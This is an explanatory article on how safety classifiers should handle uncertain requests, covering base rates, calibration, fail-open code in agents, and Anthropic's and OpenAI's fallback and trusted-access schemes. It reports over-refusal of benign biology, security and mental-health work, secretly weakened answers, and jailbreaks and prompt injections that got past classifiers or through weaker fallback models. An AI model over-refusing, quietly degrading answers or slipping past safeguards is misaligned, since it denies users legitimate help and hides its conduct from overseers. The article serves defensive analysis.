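# Fail-open and fail-closed defaults when a safety classifier is uncertain

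## What does it mean for a safety classifier to fail open or fail closed?

A safety classifier is an automated model that estimates how risky a request, a response or an action is. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots, social media platforms run them on posts, and payment companies run them on card transactions. A second piece of software, the router, uses the estimate to choose which safeguard, if any, to apply. When the estimate is inconclusive or never arrives, the system still has to handle the request. It fails open if it lets the request proceed and fails closed if it blocks or restricts it. Leaving a request waiting indefinitely effectively blocks it. If engineers don't choose a default, the default is whatever their code does when the estimate is missing.

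### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Before the chatbot answers, the classifier scores the question on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives it, say, 0.31. The operator has set a single threshold, the score at which the system switches actions, at 0.5, so the router lets the question through.

Many systems use several thresholds to divide the scale into risk tiers, such as safe, low, medium and high. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 open-source agents (programs that call a language model and act on its replies). One of them, OpenHands, divides a risk score into three levels. With tiers, the router can allow or block a request, but it can also restrict it, for instance by sending it to a fallback (a less capable model or a more limited service), or escalate it to a stronger classifier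 or a human reviewer.

The check often happens twice, once on the user's prompt and once on the model's completion. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both through a set of classifiers, so it can block a completion even when the prompt passed.

### Errors, and the arithmetic of rare harm

A false alarm, or false positive, is a benign request that the classifier flags. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request that it does not flag. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate.

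Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and use a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

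Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (under 9%) are correct. On a test set that is half harmful and half benign, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. This is why *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, also reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, just under half of the example classifier's flags would be correct.

The general rule runs through the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies it to tools that predict violent re-arrest, another rare event. By Bayes' rule,

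precision / (1 − precision) = likelihood ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate).

The likelihood ratio has to reach 999 for half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%. The example classifier's ratio is 95. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.1% to reach 999 with the same recall.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for intrusion detection, the search for attackers inside a computer network. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand.

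The classifier is still useful despite its low precision. A flagged request in the example is about 87 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only about one in 20,000 unflagged requests is harmful. A flag is therefore a good reason to act, but it is less clear that the action should be a block, because blocking every flagged request stops more than ten benign requests for each harmful one.

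### Four situations behind the word "uncertain"

The simplest case is a score near the threshold, such as 0.49 or 0.51, from a working classifier on a familiar kind of request. How the classifier labels such a request can depend on the make-up of its training set. The Qwen team at Alibaba doubled the proportion of safe examples in a classifier's training data and found that some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A fixed default for this band just moves the threshold up or down, and the right place for it depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Escalation also makes the most sense in this case, since the band can be narrow and a closer look may well find something.

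An input unlike the training data is harder to handle because its score may be far from any threshold and still mean little. One possible example is Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, which *SITO* tests alongside English and Ukrainian. A score of 0.03 on such text indicates low risk only if the classifier is calibrated for it, meaning that its probabilities match how often harm occurs. The router can't tell this from the score, so the system needs a separate test for unfamiliar input before it can apply either default. Failing closed then refuses a whole group of people because of how they write, while failing open lets people get harmful requests through by disguising them in odd language.

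Other requests are clear to the classifier, but the policy does not settle how to treat them. Qwen3Guard labels content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The operator can run it in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The Qwen team measured both with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. For the largest model, loose mode scored higher on the English prompts in ToxicChat (82.8 to 68.9), and strict mode scored higher on those in Aegis (91.4 to 76.0). The results differed because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A better classifier would not remove that disagreement, so someone has to write a rule that settles it.

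The Qwen team, however, assigned the "Controversial" label by training some models to lean strict and others to lean loose, then marking the items on which they disagreed. This procedure finds items close to the boundary, so the label probably covers both cases where policy is disputed and cases that are merely borderline. An operator who sees the label cannot tell which kind of case it is.

Finally, the router may get no usable answer because the classifier times out, crashes, or returns text that the program cannot parse. Security engineers usually have this case in mind. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, defines the two defaults by what happens when a component crashes or loses its database connection, and adopts fail-closed. Without an answer from the classifier, the best estimate of a request's risk is the base rate, which in the example is 999 benign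 requests for each harmful one. Those odds favour failing open when the worst possible harm is modest. They no longer apply if an attacker can cause the failure, because the requests that arrive during it are then no longer a typical mix.

Software often responds badly when a safety check returns no usable answer. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues found that the code approves the action if the reply is empty, the reply can't be parsed or the request fails. Five of the check's six exit paths end in approval. Two later guards would block the action if the check reported an error, but they never do because the check returns an ordinary approval instead.

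The same study found what it calls fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems. The term covers any place where a program replaces an invalid model reply with a default. One example, from the assistant JARVIS, is a routine that runs no tool unless the reply contains a "yes", which would count as failing closed in a safety check. Weng and colleagues judged 23 of the 146 cases technically exploitable, and enforcing the missing check would have narrowed the attack in only one.

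### Locks, and a principle from 1975

Buyers of electric locks face the same choice, because a lock must be either locked or unlocked when the power goes out. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) defines a "fail safe" lock as one that is unlocked without power and a "fail secure" lock as one that is locked. It recommends fail-secure locks for most doors and requires them for biocontainment areas, provided that people inside can still get out.

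In computing, the standard reference is a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access until the system finds a reason to grant it. (Their "safe" means shut, where the lock trade's means open, which is a good reason to prefer the plainer words "open" and "closed".)

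They gave two arguments for refusing access by default. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, and refusing access to those is safer. Second, a faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse someone who is entitled to access, and people quickly detect that. A faulty rule that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, and in normal use nobody may notice.

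The point about silent misses also applies to safety classifiers, but the point about quick detection is weaker, because a user who gets a wrongful refusal from a chatbot may leave without complaining, and even a complaint may not help. Müller (2025) reported on a Microsoft forum that the Azure filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions for licensed clinicians. Microsoft's support staff had forwarded a request for an exception, but Müller had seen no change.

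Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to deny access unless there is a reason to permit it. A safety classifier permits every request it does not flag, which makes it the exclusion-based kind of mechanism they warned against. Blocking requests during a crash follows their principle in that one case, but the 50 harmful requests that a working classifier misses still go through.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recognized that refusing access can cause harm. They listed "unauthorized denial of use", in which an intruder keeps legitimate users out, as a security violation alongside the theft and alteration of information. An outsider who can crash a fail-closed classifier can keep legitimate users out in this way. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings to prompt a careful review of a design, rather than as absolute rules.

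### What a fire door protects

In a building, the safe default depends on the door. Magnets often hold fire doors open for convenience. The Northern Ireland Fire and Rescue Service's *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025) explains a British standard under which a fire signal makes the magnet release the door, which then closes to hold back the fire. The same signal unlocks an electronically locked door on an escape route. Faults can also trigger both actions, and Aberystwyth University's *Electro Magnetic Door Holders Guidance* requires a held-open door to close when its electricity supply fails.

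*Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, requires self-closing fire doors at the openings into an exit. It also forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict escape if the device fails. A door that meets both requirements blocks fire but still lets people out, so calling it "fail closed" or "fail open" means little unless you also say what it is supposed to block or let through.

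The rule that escape doors unlock has exceptions. NIFRS warns that in a home for people with dementia, a lock that releases on every fault could let residents wander out unsupervised when a technician takes a smoke detector off its base. After a risk assessment with care staff, such a home may use a category of lock that releases on fewer kinds of fault. Some museums add a short delay, and airports may need special arrangements for doors between public and secure areas. The default depends on who is behind the door and what kind of failure has occurred. For the same reason, a classifier crash should be handled separately from a borderline score.

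### When blocking does harm

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, and the classifier correctly flags the message as being about self-harm. Any damage comes from the next step, when the system replies with a scripted warning and will not discuss the subject further.

Siddals and colleagues (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most had run into such guardrails, and for some it felt like "a rejection in a time of need". One woman had already called her local crisis line without getting help, and the chatbot kept sending her back to professionals. These refusals were the closest any participant came to reporting harm. Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, heard similar accounts from 21 adolescents who self-injure. One said that AI therapy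 products would not continue a conversation about self-injury, "and sometimes I need to talk about it".

Neither study can show how often a refusal does harm, because both are small, the participants in the earlier one had volunteered and mostly had milder conditions, and Ramirez and colleagues excluded anyone at severe risk of suicide. Ramirez and colleagues also call guardrails clinically and ethically necessary. Letting the message through is a problem too if the chatbot responds poorly. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercially available chatbot agents gave an adequate response to a crisis. With a chatbot like that, neither default helps the person writing much, and the operator would do better to work on what a flagged user gets instead of a refusal.

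## What do AI companies' systems do with requests they cannot clearly classify?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, usually has a weaker model answer a flagged request instead of refusing it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, holds some requests for a further check and lets the user switch to a weaker model rather than wait. Both companies also tighten or relax their safeguards based on what they know about the user. Anthropic has explained its reasons at length, mostly in connection with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026.

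### The launch of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 went to the public. Separate classifiers checked Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the mass collection of a model's answers to train a rival model. When one of them fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

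This kind of fallback sits between the two defaults. The system fails closed on Fable 5's abilities, but the user still gets whatever Opus 4.8 can offer. This protects people only if the weaker model can't provide the harmful help. It makes sense for advanced virology but would be useless against a request for a threatening letter, which any model can write.

In biology the block covered almost everything. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company widened them because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, and it beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could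 help someone design a dangerous virus. Even a classifier that interprets such a request correctly may be unable to tell whether it came from a gene therapist or an attacker, because the text doesn't include that information.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions interrupted wrongly. Most of the affected sessions were still probably benign. If 5% of sessions fell back and one session in a thousand was harmful (the base rate in the earlier example), only one fallback session in 50 would be harmful, even if the classifier caught every harmful session. An average over all users is also a poor guide to the effect on biologists, who would have met the fallback in most of their work.

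### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin lies between clearly benign requests and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security vulnerabilities. Clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, lie beyond the ambiguous ones. Any cautious threshold creates such a margin, but Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

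The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Someone who gets just past the classifier's boundary reaches only requests that are unlikely to do harm, and has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones. Recall on a fixed test set doesn't measure this benefit because the test doesn't include people who keep trying. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks, but nobody tried to evade them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

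The first public dispute over the margin came three days after launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

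Anthropic then ran the same material through weaker models. Several of them, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, the researchers had breached only the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the reported technique before restoring Fable 5 on July 1. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

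Anthropic reported blocking 99% of attempts that used one known technique, but gave no figure for the extra false alarms. That rate is little evidence of how well the system would block the next technique. The episode also showed that a margin gives an operator room for small failures only if other people accept that they are small. Once the government had treated an intrusion into the margin as a breach, Anthropic had a strong reason to defend the margin's outer edge as though the harm began there.

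As a longer-term response, Anthropic proposed a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Anthropic also sorted cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means the same help can serve defenders and attackers. According to SecurityBrief UK, the category determines whether the safeguards allow, monitor or block a request. Anthropic says the low-risk dual-use category overlaps considerably with the safety margin.

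### Visible and invisible safeguards

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, against using it to develop frontier language models, for instance by building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but the system weakened the answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

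In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported reactions to the covert limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. However, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity frustrating but well within Anthropic's rights.

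Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologized. From then on, it would send flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for making the original safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it and it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower, which allowed a faster launch with very few false alarms.

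This argument has some merit, because each visible refusal tells an attacker that a particular wording failed. But hiding the response also hides the mistakes, which removes the quick detection that Saltzer and Schroeder counted on. A programmer who gets a quietly weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task. They can't complain, and they have no reason to try another model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim of very few false alarms. A company spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms after the change, while Anthropic refined the visible version. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

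### The August update and the case for a broad block

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reported that a new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. With advice from outside and internal experts, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to stop and what to allow, then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

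The 85% cut implies that most of the requests the launch classifier blocked were fine to answer by Anthropic's later standard. In June, the company had no classifier that could identify them. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the narrower block lets more harmful requests through.

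Anthropic defends the original block by comparing it with a later launch. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months", and the update came 59 days after the launch. People who never ask about biology could use Fable 5 during that time with little downside, and biologists still had Opus 4.8, the model they would have been using anyway. The company also argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that someone planning it can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. To show how close the two can be, it cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from the toxic components of snake venom.

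Critics replied that the block affected the work that could benefit most from the model. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the model for refusing requests from people working on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, liked the model but thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

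Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried to use Anthropic's models while responding to a hack, but the models refused to help. Fortune (2026) reported that the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. This weakens the case for broadly blocking ordinary defensive work, since the refusal delayed a defender who could get help elsewhere. It doesn't weaken the case much where the strongest model can do something that no open model can, as Anthropic says of Fable 5 in biology.

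The argument for an early, broad block also depends on the block narrowing later, and the record on that is mixed. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and it could search source code for vulnerabilities. But each new model can restart the process with another broad block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

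### What the weaker model costs

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so comparing their scores can show how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip programming. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened, although none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. It had used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the effect on users today may be smaller. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points.

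A fallback can also make a system less safe. Anthropic tested how well Fable 5.1, with its production safeguards on, resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one evaluation, the system handed 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through a fallback. None of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself led to a successful attack. The comparison somewhat favours Fable 5.1 because the classifiers had diverted the requests that looked most suspicious, but this also means that the design sends the most likely attacks to the model with weaker defences.

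Anthropic also measured Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 without them, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. For those requests, adding a classifier and a fallback made the system more permissive than using the stronger model alone. An operator who wants a fallback to work as a safeguard therefore has to test how the weaker model behaves on the requests it will receive, as well as how capable it is.

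### Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9. Blocked requests still fall back to older models, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer the model to all users because of strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

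The mid-range Opus models now have their own fallbacks, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes by type of request.

| Flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers, with safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 answers |
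| A small set of frontier language-model development tasks | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5.5 has a biology block that Opus 5 does not. Anthropic added it because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology. Everyday health questions and secure coding, including scanning source code for vulnerabilities, are meant to be allowed on both models.

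The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger one. After a flag, the conversation in Anthropic's apps stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so one false alarm can affect a long piece of work. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

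Developers who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface (API) get a different default. A flagged request is refused unless they have configured a fallback model. At the Fable 5 launch, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that they had to set the fallback on every call. Retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. A request is also refused if the fallback model is overloaded. The API therefore fails closed when the fallback is not set or is unavailable.

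When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it did not charge for requests it blocked before any output. By September it was charging for those blocked by its biology, distillation and language-model development classifiers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says its false-alarm rates are lowest in these categories. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive, but users also pay it when a classifier blocks a benign request by mistake.

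### OpenAI's additional checks

OpenAI introduced a different procedure with its GPT-5.6 models. When its systems consider a request or response involving cybersecurity or biology risky, the user sees a message that additional safety checks are running. The response continues if the checks find it safe. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". While waiting, the user may be able to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use these checks. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user.

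An uncertain flag therefore mostly causes delay, at least when the check clears the request. OpenAI lets the user choose whether to switch to a weaker model, while Anthropic's apps switch automatically unless the user has changed the setting. Like Anthropic's design, OpenAI's relies on the weaker model being unable to do much harm, since that model, Luna, answers without the additional check.

A high volume of recent requests that look risky can also trigger the checks. The checks may then run for a time on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, even those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. New risky activity extends this period. A user who thinks this is a mistake can send feedback, but that does not lift the checks immediately.

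Looking at an account's history is statistically sound because the history changes the base rate. If it raises the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the share of correct flags from the earlier example classifier rises from under 9% to almost half. But a professional who tests software for security flaws will build up much the same history as an attacker, so OpenAI's rule concentrates false alarms on such people and then extends those alarms to the rest of their work.

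On the API, OpenAI can go further and temporarily revoke access to a model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, its labels for the most dangerous levels of capability. When a customer's software attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. The safeguards depend on the rating, so they extend to later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra whenever OpenAI gives them one of these ratings.

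According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. Notebookcheck reports that the checks running alongside Astra sometimes mistake harmless work for misuse and slow it down.

### Distress and uncertain age

ChatGPT also switches models over emotional content, but to a more careful model rather than a weaker one. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so a false alarm means a slower reply and perhaps a less familiar tone, but the user still gets a capable answer. Some users objected because they had not asked for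 the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switching applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. That is less visible than a notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it.

The same month, OpenAI described a classifier that would estimate whether a user is under 18. When the system wasn't confident or had too little information, it would default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT, which restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI began rolling the classifier out in January 2026, using signals such as the account's age, the hours when the user is active and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can verify their age to regain full access.

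This default is fail-closed, but adults can override it by proving their age. That suits the problem because people can prove their age, unlike their intent. The default burdens adults who lack suitable documents or don't want to submit a selfie or an ID to use a chatbot. It also doesn't protect a teenager whom the classifier labels an adult with high confidence, because it applies only when the classifier's confidence is low.

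### Trusted access

Companies can also resolve some of the uncertainty about dangerous subjects by verifying users. Under trusted access, a company checks who a user is and what work they do, and then lowers its safeguards for them. The base rate of harmful requests is lower among verified users and higher among users with suspicious account histories. If one request in 10,000 from verified security professionals is harmful, fewer than 1% of the example classifier's flags on their requests would be correct. Blocking every flagged request would stop more than a hundred legitimate requests for each harmful one.

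Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reports that customers in its highest tiers could use a model that refuses less, for example to inspect compiled software for malware without its source code. OpenAI's newer access level, Daybreak Blue, covers only the approved person or service working in a particular project, with a particular model and product. A more permissive level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval.

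Knowing who the user is isn't always enough to classify a request, because an employee may misuse approved access and an attacker may steal it. OpenAI therefore tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed action with the scope the customer has authorized. It also tells them to deny unauthorized actions, pause ambiguous ones for human approval and "fail closed when review is unavailable".

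Trusted access also leaves out many people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic's life-sciences programme was open only to US organisations in September 2026, and its cybersecurity programme doesn't currently include Opus 5.5. OpenAI offers trusted access for biology to researchers at approved organisations. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have the same benign purpose as a verified user but no way to prove it, so their requests still go through the ordinary safeguards.

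## Can a safety classifier's confidence be trusted?

A safety classifier's raw confidence score mostly can't be trusted. A router can apply its default for uncertain requests only if the score shows which requests are uncertain. Researchers have found that most classifiers built on language models are overconfident, meaning they assign high confidence to many wrong decisions. An operator can partly correct this with labelled examples from its own service, but the correction is harder when harmful requests are rare.

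### Reading a score from a language model

A classifier built on a language model answers in words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Just before it answers, the model computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The usual way to get a score is to take the logits of the two labels, ignore every other token, and rescale:

P(unsafe) = e^(logit of "unsafe") / (e^(logit of "unsafe") + e^(logit of "safe")).

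The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 3 in favour of "unsafe" gives 95%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. For example, a request with a 3% probability of being unsafe gets the label "safe" with 97% confidence.

The other method is to ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a number from 1 to 10. This is the simplest option with providers that hide token probabilities, but it works badly when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that stated confidence gave a recall of zero on several datasets at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is probably because a coarse scale gives many benign and harmful items the same top score, so no threshold can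 separate them.

### Calibration error

If a classifier is calibrated, its decisions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The standard measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N decisions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions n:

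ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 decisions.

| Confidence | Decisions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 | 45 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 | 60 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 7.0 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 9.5% | 189 |

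If the router escalates every decision made with less than 90% confidence, reviewers get 300 cases, including 105 of the errors. The other 84 errors take effect automatically. Whether the system fails open or closed doesn't affect them, because the classifier confidently labelled a harmful request safe or a benign one unsafe.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score either. A classifier that gave every decision 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help in choosing which decisions to escalate.

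*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models (language models trained as safety classifiers) on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on model responses. Anything over 10% is usually considered poor. Several guards made most of their decisions with 90% to 100% confidence.

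Attacks made calibration worse. On prompts that used jailbreak techniques, the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues also showed that a single word can change a score substantially. Meta's Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but only 18% when the prompt was the word "unsafe".

### Temperature scaling

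The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T. If T is greater than 1, all the probabilities move towards 50%. With a T of 3, a logit gap of 6 becomes 2, so a probability of 99.8% falls to 88%. A gap of 3 becomes 1, so 95% falls to 73%. The requests keep the same ranking, and no score crosses 50%, so the classifier's labels stay the same. An operator picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

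Temperature scaling makes a threshold easier to interpret. An operator who wants to escalate every request with less than a 90% chance of being classified correctly can do roughly that by setting the threshold at 90%. But the operator could escalate the same requests by setting a higher threshold on the raw scores, because scaling doesn't change the order of the scores. A confident error still ranks above a less confident correct decision.

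How well the repair works also depends on which examples the operator uses to choose T. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got much larger gains by choosing T on half of a pooled set of test items and measuring ECE on the other half. The ECE of six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, from between 12.5% and 36.8% to between 3.5% and 11.8%. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference, but an operator should probably expect the larger gains only with labelled examples that resemble its own traffic.

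### Opposite errors on the same items

Hu built Safety-Flag to compare classifiers on identical items. It draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, about 1,400 in total, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. The items cover dangerous requests, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue, statements about social groups, immoral everyday actions and harmless questions that look dangerous. Each of the six general models had to choose between (A), flag, and (B), do not flag, and Hu measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two letters. Hu also tested four dedicated guards on all the items except those from the everyday morality benchmark, which the guards weren't built for.

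| General model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the most confident half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
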